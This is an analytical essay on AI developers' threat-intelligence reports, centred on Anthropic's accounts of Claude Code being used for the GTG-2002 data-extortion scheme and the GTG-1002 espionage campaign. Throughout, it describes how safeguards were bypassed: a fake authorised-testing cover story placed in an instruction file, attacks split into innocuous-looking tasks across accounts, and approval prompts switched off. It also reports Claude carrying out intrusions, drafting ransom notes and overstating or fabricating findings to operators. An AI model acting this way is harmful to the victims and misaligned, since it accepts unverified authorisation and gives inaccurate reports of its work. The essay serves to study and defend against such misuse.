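# AI Agents in Extortion and Espionage: What Developers' Threat Reports Show About Misuse and Accident

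## Background: threat reports, coding agents, misuse and accident

Language models can now operate computers, and criminals and intelligence services have started using them to break into other people's networks. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described two cases in which its coding tool, Claude Code, carried out much of the break-in. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) attributes the first, a data-extortion scheme, to an actor labeled GTG-2002. The second was an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002.

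People who study the risks of AI usually sort harms by their origin. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. An accident is harm from an AI system that neither its user nor its developer intended. When a person orders a break-in and a model carries it out, the harm may be misuse, an accident or both. The order points to misuse, but the person who gave it may not know which machines the model entered or what it copied, and may not have wanted all of it. Classifying the harm requires knowing who did what, and the main source for that is the companies whose models the attackers used.

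### Threat reports

A threat-intelligence disclosure is a report in which an AI developer describes malicious use of its models that it found and stopped. OpenAI has published such reports since early 2024, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also publish them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) states that the aim is to help the industry and the wider public identify and avoid these threats.

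Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that investigates misuse, describes the process behind a disclosure. An investigation begins with a lead from automated detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, public sources or partners who share intelligence. Investigators then work out what the person was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they attribute the activity, meaning they identify who is behind it. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's policies and its classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for signs of abuse. They also share some findings with governments, partners and the public.

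The public therefore reads a condensed selection. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe an analysis of a large set of banned accounts, which drew on summaries Anthropic wrote of the activity it had observed in each account. The cases that get a full write-up are also unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which identifies each actor by a "GTG" (Generative Threat Group) number, presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company had found, not as typical misuse.

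A developer has the user's requests, the files the user uploaded and the model's replies, but it usually knows much less about what happened to the victim. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the main evidence of the damage done by a scam network that probably operated from Cambodia is text that the scammers typed or pasted into ChatGPT. The text suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not independently verify either figure. The same report covers a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert propaganda campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead anyway only because the user later came back for help editing status reports.

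Attackers also spread their work over several models, so no single developer has a record of all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The developer has a fuller record when attackers use an agent, because the output of each command run on the victim's machine goes back to the model. Even then, the developer has no record of what the attacker did by hand or with another company's tools.

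Google and Microsoft are in a somewhat different position because they also sell security services. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws both on activity in Google's own Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that organisations call in after a breach. This gives Google some view of the victim's side, but it may lack records of how the attacker used AI. In one case, its analysts obtained a criminal group's program for getting around two-factor login on a popular administration tool. The program exploited a zero-day, a flaw that the tool's makers did not yet know about. The analysts concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but they had to infer this from the code's textbook formatting, extensive explanatory comments and invented severity score. They did not think the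 model was Gemini, so they had no record of the conversation that produced the code.

There is still little independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis for governments by more than 100 experts, notes growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks, but the evidence it cites comes from AI companies' security analyses.

### How a coding agent works

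On its own, a language model only produces text. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, is a language model that can run commands, edit files and use tools over many steps. The person who directs it is the operator.

Suppose a public library's website shows the wrong closing time after the clocks change, and a librarian asks a coding agent to fix it. The model reads the request and chooses to start by searching the site's files for the code that handles opening hours. The search output goes back to the model as text. The model then opens the most likely file, finds a line that ignores summer time, changes it and runs a test. The test fails because a second file relies on the old line. The model reads the error message, changes the second file and runs the test again. When the test passes, the model writes a short summary for the librarian and stops.

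The basic design of a coding agent is just a loop in which the model reads the goal, chooses a step, runs a tool, reads the result, and repeats. The librarian gave one instruction, and the model chose every later step, including a change to a file the librarian may never have heard of. Operators can usually set how often the agent must pause for approval, from every command to hardly ever.

The model works on files indirectly, by producing requests to run commands. Ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, runs each command and returns the output. Scaffolding also gives the model its tools, memory and sequence of tasks. It can be simple or elaborate. It can save notes to a file so that work resumes the next day, or let one copy of the model divide a job among several others. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter more and more in attacks, because good scaffolding lets a model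 move from one stage of an intrusion to the next without waiting for a human.

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, and four of them are enough to follow most cases. Reconnaissance is finding targets. Exploitation is getting in, for instance through a flaw in outdated software. Lateral movement is spreading from the first machine to others on the same network, often with passwords found along the way. Exfiltration is taking data out. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides intrusions much more finely, into 14 categories and hundreds of techniques.

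None of these stages is criminal in itself. A hospital may hire a security firm to carry out all four against its own network and copy out a dummy file at the end as proof. The firm differs from a criminal intruder in having authorisation, which is permission from a system's owner to test or enter it. The two can be very hard for a model to tell apart, because their commands can be identical and authorisation is granted outside the conversation, so the model usually has only the operator's word for it. Attackers take advantage of this. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes users who ask a model to respond as a trusted security analyst, or who pose as students of the subject, to get past its safeguards.

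The loop also suits intrusion, much of which is trying something, reading an error message and trying something else, as the agent did with the library's website.

### Adviser, author, executor

The phrase "hackers used AI" can describe very different events, with different implications for who caused the harm. Separating three roles for the model helps distinguish these events.

A person who uses a model as an adviser asks it questions and does the rest of the work themselves. For example, someone who has already broken into a company's network might paste in a list of its machines and ask which are worth attention. Microsoft found that attackers typically used AI this way during lateral movement. They used it to analyse the network and choose a route, but did not automate the movement itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that malicious actors, like everyone else, most commonly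 used AI for research and troubleshooting.

As an author, the model writes something that a human then runs or sends, such as a malicious program or a phishing email (a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password). Microsoft reports that Coral Sleet, a North Korean group, used AI coding tools to generate, refine and rewrite parts of its malware. The human may understand little of the code but still decides when to release it and against whom. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that attackers generally kept control of objectives, targets and deployment.

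As an executor, the model itself takes the harmful step on a real system. It issues a command, and the scaffolding runs it on the victim's machine without a human in between. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that models were now performing attacks, "not just advising on how to carry them out". Its September 2026 report describes an operator giving the agent a stolen password and a general goal, such as retrieving an organisation's data. The agent then examines the network, writes and runs scripts, summarises what it has found and continues until the task is complete. Anthropic says that, very often, the operator may not directly understand the network and leaves the specifics to the model.

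The boundaries are not always clear. An operator who reads and approves every command still makes much of the decision, so the model's role is close to an author's. An operator who sets a goal in the evening and collects the results in the morning has delegated nearly all the steps. Some cases involve no coding agent in the usual sense. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the victim's screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Humans wrote the program, but the model picks the actions on the victim's phone and nobody reviews them, so this also counts as execution by the model.

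One operation can involve all three roles. Anthropic described the model in the extortion case as "both a technical consultant and active operator", so the role has to be established separately for each stage of an intrusion. The standard vocabulary, MITRE ATT&CK, does little to help because it records which technique an attacker used, and a stolen password gets the same entry whether a person or a model typed it in. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for a model that links the stages together or changes course by itself, and they want MITRE to add such categories. The need for them is growing, as the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents.

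### Accident, misuse and structure

The division of AI risks into misuse and accident predates all of these systems. It was already the prevailing approach in the field when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* to add a category they thought it left out.

They define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, with malicious motives as the clearest case. Their examples include deepfakes (realistic synthetic video or audio) made for political disruption. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They add a third category, structural risk, in which a technology does harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Their example is Europe's railways before 1914. On one prominent account of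 the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. AI might have a similar effect if it made missiles and submarines easier to track, because a state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would be under pressure to strike early.

A single event can have more than one kind of cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death simply an accident, but Zwetsloot and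 Dafoe argue that the explanation should include competition and career incentives.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the older categories of misuse and accident both consider only "the last step in a causal chain", either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. They wanted analysts to look further back. But placing a person at the last step of misuse also assumes that a human performs the harmful act, or directs it closely enough for the system to count as a tool. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not argue for this assumption, and in 2019 they had little reason to. The person who makes a deepfake chooses the face, the words and the audience. Even in their most automated example, a drone that carries a bomb and recognises its own target, somebody has armed the drone and decided what it should look for.

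The assumption holds for a model that advises, and it mostly holds for one that writes code for a human to run. It is much less secure for a model that carries out the actions itself. For example, an operator might tell an agent to steal one company's payroll records. Along the way, the agent might find a password for a supplier's network, use it, and bring down a server there. The operator didn't ask for this second crime and may never learn that the supplier exists. The theft is misuse by any ordinary definition. The broken server looks more like an accident, since neither the operator nor the developer intended it, but it would not have happened without the criminal order.

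A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not want, and misalignment is one possible cause of an accident. Anthropic forbids its customers to use Claude for break-ins, so if Claude carries one out at an operator's request, it does what the operator asked but not what its developer wanted. Whether that counts as misalignment, a failure of safeguards or simply misuse depends on whose intention the definition refers to, and writers disagree about that. Official classifications tend to settle the question in advance. For example, Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they place cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control over AI under malfunctions.

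## The data-extortion case reported in August 2025

GTG-2002 broke into organisations' networks, copied sensitive files and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. This is data extortion, which is related to ransomware. A ransomware gang encrypts the victim's files and sells the key, so a victim with good backups can sometimes recover without paying, but backups don't help against a threat to publish. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, payable in Bitcoin, and the ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

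Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* (2025). In an interview with The Verge, excerpted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* (2025), he said that a single sophisticated person with an agent's help can now do what might have taken a team.

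Anthropic calls this way of working "vibe hacking". The term comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want in ordinary language and a model writes it. Vibe hacking applies the same approach to intrusion, with a coding agent carrying out operations on the victim's network. In a video Anthropic released about the report (partial transcript on Hugging Face), one of the company's investigators explains that a vibe hacker doesn't need the technical skills to write or run code.

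That part of the definition does not fit GTG-2002 well. The operator gave the agent detailed written methods for attacking a network, and Anthropic (2025) calls the operator a sophisticated cybercriminal in the report's web summary. The agent mostly saved this person labour. A better example of AI replacing skill is the ransomware seller described elsewhere in the August report, who apparently could not get encryption to work without Claude.

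### The instruction file

Claude Code can take instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives the model the same background for every request. Programmers typically use the file to record how a project is organised and how they like things done. GTG-2002's operator put a cover story and a set of preferred methods in it.

The operator's cover story was that they tested network security under official support contracts. The model had no evidence of this beyond the operator's claim. Because the claim was in the file, it accompanied every request, and the operator did not have to repeat it for each new network. In the video transcript on Hugging Face, an investigator says the actor "found the right prompt and put it in the right place" to get past both the model's training and the defences behind it.

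Anthropic says the rest of the file contained attack methods and a scheme for prioritizing targets. The company's illustrative version of the file also has a seven-step checklist for each new network, a request for replies in Russian, and reminders to avoid detection and create few files. Most of this is compatible with the cover story, since legitimate testers sometimes try to avoid detection too.

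Anthropic describes the file as "simply a preferential guide" and says the model still made the decisions. Alex Moix, an investigator on the team, says in the video that the operator suggested how to proceed but also told the model to use whatever it knew and to keep trying until something worked.

### What the model and the operator did in each phase

Anthropic divides the operation into five phases, starting with reconnaissance. The model scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff connect to an office network from outside, and wrote programs that sorted possible entry points by country and type of technology. The investigators say in the transcript on Hugging Face that the operator chose organisations in any sector that used a certain type of VPN, for which the operator might already have passwords or could guess them. One victim was a church, which probably had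 no automated defences.

The next phase was getting into networks and collecting passwords. Once inside a network, the model scanned it, identified critical machines, such as the servers that control logins, and extracted several sets of credentials. The operator seems to have contributed more to the initial entry. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, adds that the actor in the earlier extortion case began with compromised VPNs, which already gave access to the internal network. The August report says the model provided direct support during live intrusions, including guidance on how to gain higher privileges and spread, which suggests that the operator was present for at least some of the work.

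In the third phase the model mostly wrote malicious software. It disguised versions of an existing tunnelling tool, which attackers use to carry traffic through a network's defences, so that Windows' built-in antivirus program would not recognise them. It then wrote new code that did not use the original tool's components. When the first attempts failed, the model came up with other ways to hide the programs. The operator had it disguise some of them as legitimate Microsoft tools.

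In the fourth step, exfiltration, the model extracted data from several organisations, including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. According to Anthropic, the data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents controlled under US arms-export rules. The model also sorted thousands of records by how the operator could make money from them. This probably saved a lot of time, since one person would struggle to read several organisations' files in a month. One investigator says in the video that the agent could break in, find the data and remove it before a human defender had time to review an alert.

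Moix says that in the last phase, once the model had collected a victim's data, the operator asked it to analyse the data and develop an extortion scheme. The model produced what Anthropic calls "profit plans", with options to blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or blackmail the individuals whose details were in the files. The model also wrote ransom notes containing the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, threats based on its industry's regulations, and penalties that increased over time. Each victim got its own contact address. The notes appeared on the victims' machines at start-up, although Anthropic does not make clear whether the model or the operator installed them.

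The agent then moved on to the next victim, with what an investigator in the video calls "some gentle steering" from the operator.

### The decisions credited to the model

Anthropic credits the model with "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how best to penetrate a network, which data to take and how to word the demands. Elsewhere in the report, it adds the size of the ransom. In its web summary, Anthropic writes that Claude "was allowed to make" such decisions. This wording is more precise because the operator had chosen to delegate them and could have taken them back.

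The agent probably had the least choice in how to enter a network. The operator already had preferred methods and, in at least some cases, working access, so much of what remained for the agent to decide was how to move through the network after login.

The model had more freedom in choosing the data. At the church, it looked for machines belonging to administrators and financial staff and found donor records. The operator had asked for an extortion scheme in general terms. In the transcript on Hugging Face, Moix says the model identified that the operator could threaten to reveal who had given money and how much, and that the church might pay to spare its parishioners this.

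The model analysed the stolen financial records to set the ransom. Anthropic writes that it calculated "optimal ransom amounts", which is a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. A budget can show what an organisation is able to pay, but it is a poor guide to what the organisation will agree to pay, and Anthropic does not report that any victim paid. Anthropic's illustrative profit plan includes an estimate of the chance of success, but it is hard to see how the model could have estimated this reliably.

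The wording of the ransom notes was based on the same analysis. The example Anthropic prints is addressed to a company with defence contracts. Its threats include telling export-control agencies, competitors and the press what had leaked. It lists the contracts and licences the company could lose and presents the ransom as a fraction of those losses.

Anthropic does not report how often the operator rewrote an extortion note, changed an amount or rejected a plan, so the evidence fits equally well whether the model made these decisions or only drafted proposals for the operator to approve. By contrast, each command during the intrusion took effect as soon as it ran. In the August report's illustrative session summary, the operator had switched off the agent's requests for confirmation. If that reflects the real sessions, no human approved the individual steps.

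A claim of authorised testing can explain scanning a network, breaking into it and even copying out some files, but not a demand for Bitcoin. By the time the model was comparing blackmail with selling data to criminals, its own output made the purpose of the operation plain. For the first victim, the theft may already have been complete when the operator first asked for an extortion scheme, so the purpose may not have been clear during the theft. That is less plausible for later victims, if the model still had its earlier work in context. The illustrative summary even lists making money on the black market among the operator's original requests. This matters to whether "misuse" fully describes the case, since the model went on working when the cover story no longer made sense.

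### How closely the human directed it

In August 2025 Anthropic's staff emphasised how much Claude had done. The report's conclusions about the case state that AI "makes both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation, and monetization". Klein told The Verge, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Moix said in the video that Claude was effectively "on keyboard" and that the actor would "gently nudge" it.

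In its November report, Anthropic described the same case quite differently, writing that "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". The company was introducing an espionage campaign in which, by its account, humans intervened much less.

Some of the difference comes from what each report compared GTG-2002 with. The August report compared it with criminals who ask a chatbot for advice, which makes its agent look very independent. The November report compared it with a more automated operation, which makes the agent look closely supervised. In both reports, the comparison makes the newly announced case more striking. But this can't account for the whole discrepancy. A person who gently nudges an agent is not directing operations in the usual sense, and if humans were directing operations, it is odd to credit the model with strategic decisions about targeting.

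The details in the August report mostly support the November description. The operator chose the crime, the kind of victim and the preferred methods, and then asked for the extortion scheme. Anthropic summarizes the phases with words such as "assistance", "guidance" and "support". Its illustrative account of one intrusion includes a list of targets the operator had abandoned and a series of specific requests, such as repairing a tool, locating the financial systems and obtaining citizens' records. The operator seems to have followed the work and stepped in often. The disabled confirmations and the agent's progress from one victim to the next count against the November description.

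The human probably chose the victims and set the goals, while the model chose and ran many of the individual commands. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how long the model worked between the human's instructions. Anthropic estimated the human share of the effort in the espionage campaign, but it has published no such estimate for GTG-2002. A count of the operator's instructions per victim would answer most of the question.

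### An assistant across nine months in Vietnam

The August report also covers a nine-month campaign in which a Chinese actor used Claude against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Claude was involved in almost every part of the operation, but in a more limited role. Anthropic based its attribution on the actor's methods, its use of Chinese and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese strategic interests in Southeast Asia.

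This actor used Claude for 12 of the 14 attacker tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. Claude wrote scanning tools, improved the actor's password-cracking methods, analysed reconnaissance results and helped plan movement through networks. Anthropic calls Claude an assistant and lists its roles as technical adviser, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant. The actor was already competent with Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. Claude was an adviser and an author in the terms used earlier, and the report does not describe it as running the intrusions.

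The figure of 12 out of 14 counts the kinds of task the model helped with, not how far AI had taken over. Guru and colleagues later compared the number of techniques each banned account had used with a risk score that partly reflects how much the model could contribute to the harm, and found a correlation of only 0.27.

An attack can be just as serious when the model plays a smaller role. According to the full report, the actor "appears to have compromised" large telecoms companies in Vietnam, along with government databases and systems for managing agriculture, probably to collect intelligence. Anthropic's accompanying web summary refers only to "an attempt to compromise" telecommunications infrastructure. The full report is more specific, but "appears" still leaves some doubt. If the full report is right, a skilled team with an AI assistant may have done more lasting damage than the extortionist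 whose agent did much of the hacking.

### The evidence and the response

The most vivid material on GTG-2002 in the August report is a set of examples labelled "simulated". They include an instruction file, a session summary, an analysis written after a break-in, a profit plan and a ransom note. According to the captions in Anthropic's web summary, its threat intelligence team created them for research and demonstration after analysing files from the real operation. They presumably resemble what the investigators saw, but their exact wording is not evidence of what the operator typed or how the model replied. The report's own prose is better support for the main claims, because there Anthropic states directly that the model harvested credentials, extracted data and wrote the ransom notes.

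Outsiders have little information to test those statements against. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic declined to identify the victims. By contrast, the August report's account of the ransomware seller includes prices, forum names and copies of the advertisements, so another researcher could look for them.

The basic numbers are uncertain. The full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations, and the web summary says the actor targeted them, so it is unclear whether the operator broke into all 17. Gizmodo says the operation lasted more than three months, while the August report mentions 17 organisations "in just the last month". Both could be true if the count covers only the final part of a longer campaign. Gizmodo also calls the scheme the most profitable AI-enabled cybercrime to date, but adds that nobody knows how much the hacker collected or how many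 victims paid. The August report gives no figure for income.

Anthropic's investigators found both GTG-2002 and the Vietnam actor through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts look for suspicious activity instead of waiting for an automated system to flag it. In the transcript on Hugging Face, they list the automated safeguards the company had in place: the model's training to refuse, classifiers that screen activity, rules that examine prompts afterwards, and checks for suspicious signs when someone opens an account. None of these seems to have stopped the extortionist before the attacks on the 17 organisations, and the Vietnam campaign went on for nine months.

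Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. It added another detection method so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar behaviour, and it gave technical indicators of the attack to partners and the authorities. In the video, the investigators explain that defenders' requests look much like a criminal's, so the company does not train Claude to refuse all hacking. The two are hard to tell apart in the early phases of an operation such as GTG-2002's, but much easier in the last phase, since a legitimate tester has no need for a ransom note with a payment deadline.

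Anthropic expected such operations to become more common. In September 2026, it reported that it had disrupted several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one breach, the operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay.

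## The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after describing the extortion case, Anthropic detected a second operation in which Claude Code did much of the hacking. The group behind it, GTG-1002, wanted intelligence rather than a ransom. It tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic investigated for ten days, confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" and published its findings on 13 November.

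GTG-2002 was probably one person steering an agent from victim to victim. GTG-1002 built software that ran many copies of Claude against several targets at once and paused for human approval at a few points. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Outside specialists have questioned what that figure means.

### Targets and attribution

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that most of the attempted breaches failed (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic has not explained why. Press coverage sometimes confused the targets with the victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, gives 30 as the number of organisations breached.

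Anthropic has not named the targets. According to the full report, the organisations the group got into included major technology corporations and government agencies. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that some of the intrusions yielded sensitive information and that the US government was not among the victims. Anthropic would not comment on whether the group had targeted any part of the US government. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack on the United States. The published evidence neither confirms nor rules this out, because nobody has said where the corporate victims are based.

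Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that the report did not explain how the company identified the hackers. Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

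The office hours are weak evidence by themselves, because a private contractor might keep the same hours and a careful impostor could fake them. Shared infrastructure is better evidence, but Anthropic has not published that evidence. The MITRE ATT&CK entry for the campaign uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence".

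Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought Claude was an odd choice for a Chinese state group, which could use a private model and was likely to be caught by an American company with a threat-intelligence team. She suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that they chose an American model because American models were the best available. His explanation fits the evidence better, since the group tried to hide by spreading its activity over many accounts and routing it through a private network that disguised its origin.

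### How the framework divided the work

The campaign depended on what Anthropic called a framework, the scaffolding that the group built around Claude. People built it, and Klein called that the hardest part of the whole system. An operator could then enter a target and click a button to start.

The framework connected Claude to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model use outside software. Most of these programs were free security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, that legitimate testers also use. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The group focused its own engineering on making existing tools work together, so that Claude could operate several of them and resume work it had stopped days earlier.

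Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. The campaign is poor evidence for this, because GTG-1002 was well funded and had the skill to build the framework. Better evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working, and that anyone could get much of the same scaffolding by downloading publicly available frameworks.

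The framework also helped the group get past Claude's safeguards. Each copy of the model received a narrow technical task, such as scanning a system for flaws or checking whether a password worked. A request to check a password doesn't show whether the password was stolen. The group also spread the tasks across separate accounts, so no account's history showed the whole attack.

Anthropic is not consistent about who broke the attack into tasks. In one passage of the full report, Claude acts as the coordinator and assigns work to other copies. In the next, "orchestration logic" in the framework keeps track of the attack and moves it from phase to phase. In the web summary, Anthropic writes that the attackers divided the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. If one copy of Claude planned the intrusion, it had far more information about the attack than a copy that only scanned a server,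 which makes it harder to argue that the attackers hid their purpose from the model.

The operators also used a cover story. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive tests. According to the web summary, they told Claude that it worked for such a firm. Graham said the group used this deception "in some instances", so they may not have used it for every task. As in the extortion case, Claude had no evidence for the story beyond the operators' own claims.

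### The six phases and the human decisions

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, human operators chose the targets with almost no involvement from Claude. They also had to overcome Claude's training to refuse harmful requests during this phase.

The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude examined the systems of several organisations at once and kept a separate record for each. It catalogued hundreds of services, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases. Anthropic says people gave little guidance but reviewed the results. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent the operator a list of a target's systems and did not start testing them for weaknesses until a human had looked at the list.

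Exploitation came third, and Anthropic gives an example that compares the model's work with the human's. Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code worked and produced a report. An operator read the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then entered the system and began exploring the network behind it. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

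In this example, the operator gave approval fairly late. Claude had already confirmed that its code worked, apparently by getting a response from the target's own system, so the first hostile contact happened before the operator approved the full break-in.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. How much of this a human had to approve is unclear. Anthropic's overview of the campaign says people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but its account of this phase says they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". On the second description, Claude could enter many ordinary machines without approval. Anthropic also says Claude systematically tested stolen credentials on other systems, which is itself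 a way of using them.

The fifth phase was data collection, where Anthropic thinks the model had the most independence. In the second worked example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It then created a hidden account so the group could return, downloaded the results, sorted them by their value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the summary and approving the final choice of data to take.

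By then the model had copied the data and created the hidden account. Anthropic does not say whether the download went to a machine inside the victim's network or to one the group controlled. The MITRE ATT&CK entry treats the download as preparation for exfiltration. But Claude does not run on the victim's computers, so any file it read had already left the network. The operator's approval therefore determined what the group would keep, but it came too late to prevent all of the theft.

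As in the extortion case, the cover story is least convincing once the model is handling stolen data, since a real tester would have no reason to rank a client's secrets by intelligence value. Dividing the work may have helped the group here too, because a copy of Claude that only received files to sort might not have known how the group got them. This division is less help in the worked example, where the same sequence runs from the stolen login to the ranking.

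The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept notes on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the methods that had worked. Operators could use these notes to hand work to each other or to resume after an interruption. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term operations. If so, banning the accounts ended Claude's part in the campaign but may not have removed the intruders from the victims' networks.

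### What the operators controlled

Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. These included which target to choose, when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take and keep. A senior intelligence officer might want to reserve such decisions. Most of the choices in between were not among them, such as which internal machines to examine, which passwords to try where, and which records looked interesting.

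In the two worked examples, the operator accounted for about 3 to 5% of the total time, if the shortest human time is paired with the shortest model time and the longest with the longest. The examples leave out the time people spent building the framework and choosing targets. Time is also an imperfect measure of the human role, because a few minutes spent deciding whether to break into a government agency may matter more than hours of machine scanning.

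Still, a two-minute review can't be very thorough. The operator read a summary Claude had written of its own work, and could refuse permission or ask for more. Someone approving an exploit from that summary would know the target and the general method, but might know little about the individual steps. For most of the campaign, then, the model carried out the work and the operators authorised it in large blocks.

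Graham presented the need for approval as a limitation of the technology. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points" and that the models still asked for permission to proceed. The evidence is also consistent with the group having built the pauses into its framework to keep control over risky steps. A spy agency has good reasons to want people, rather than software, to decide which foreign ministry to break into. If the pauses were a design choice, another group could remove them without waiting for a better model.

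In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that humans in later operations still set targets and reviewed what the agents took. Its summary did not mention humans approving exploitation or the use of stolen credentials. Attackers may have begun to skip those approvals, or Anthropic may have kept the description short.

### Overstated and invented findings

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" in its output to the operators. It sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham told Congress that Claude also reported succeeding when it had not.

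These are hallucinations, false information that a language model presents as true. Programmers encounter the same problem when a coding agent says it has fixed a bug and the program still fails. Anthropic does not suggest that Claude was trying to obstruct the attack, and nothing the company has published indicates that it was.

The errors differ in how much trouble they cause an attacker. An invented password is fairly easy to catch because it fails the first time someone tries it. A claim that a document is secret takes longer to check, since somebody has to know what is already public. A false report of success could be worse still if the operators planned around access they didn't have. The framework also used Claude's notes to plan later work, so a false entry in one session could cause errors in the next.

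Anthropic concludes that the operators had to validate all of the model's claims carefully, and that this reduced the campaign's effectiveness. This is hard to reconcile with the worked examples, in which a human spends no more than twenty minutes on the results of several hours' work. The operators may have done their checking at other times, which the examples don't count, or they may have checked only the claims they meant to act on and accepted some errors in the rest. Anthropic gives no error rate and does not say how many hours the group lost, so readers can't tell which explanation, if either, is right.

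The same gap affects Anthropic's estimate of how much labour the group saved. Klein and Graham both said the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham described the estimate as preliminary. A human team makes mistakes too, but its members can usually explain what they did and be held accountable for it. If one operator had to recheck much of what Claude reported, the real saving was smaller. Anthropic does not say whether its estimate accounts for this rechecking.

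Hallucination also weakened the operators' control over the campaign. Each approval depended on the model's reported findings, so an operator could authorise a step based on false information. In September 2025 this mostly seems to have wasted the attackers' time. But an agent that misidentified a system could also lead its operator to approve an intrusion into the wrong organisation, though Anthropic does not report that this happened.

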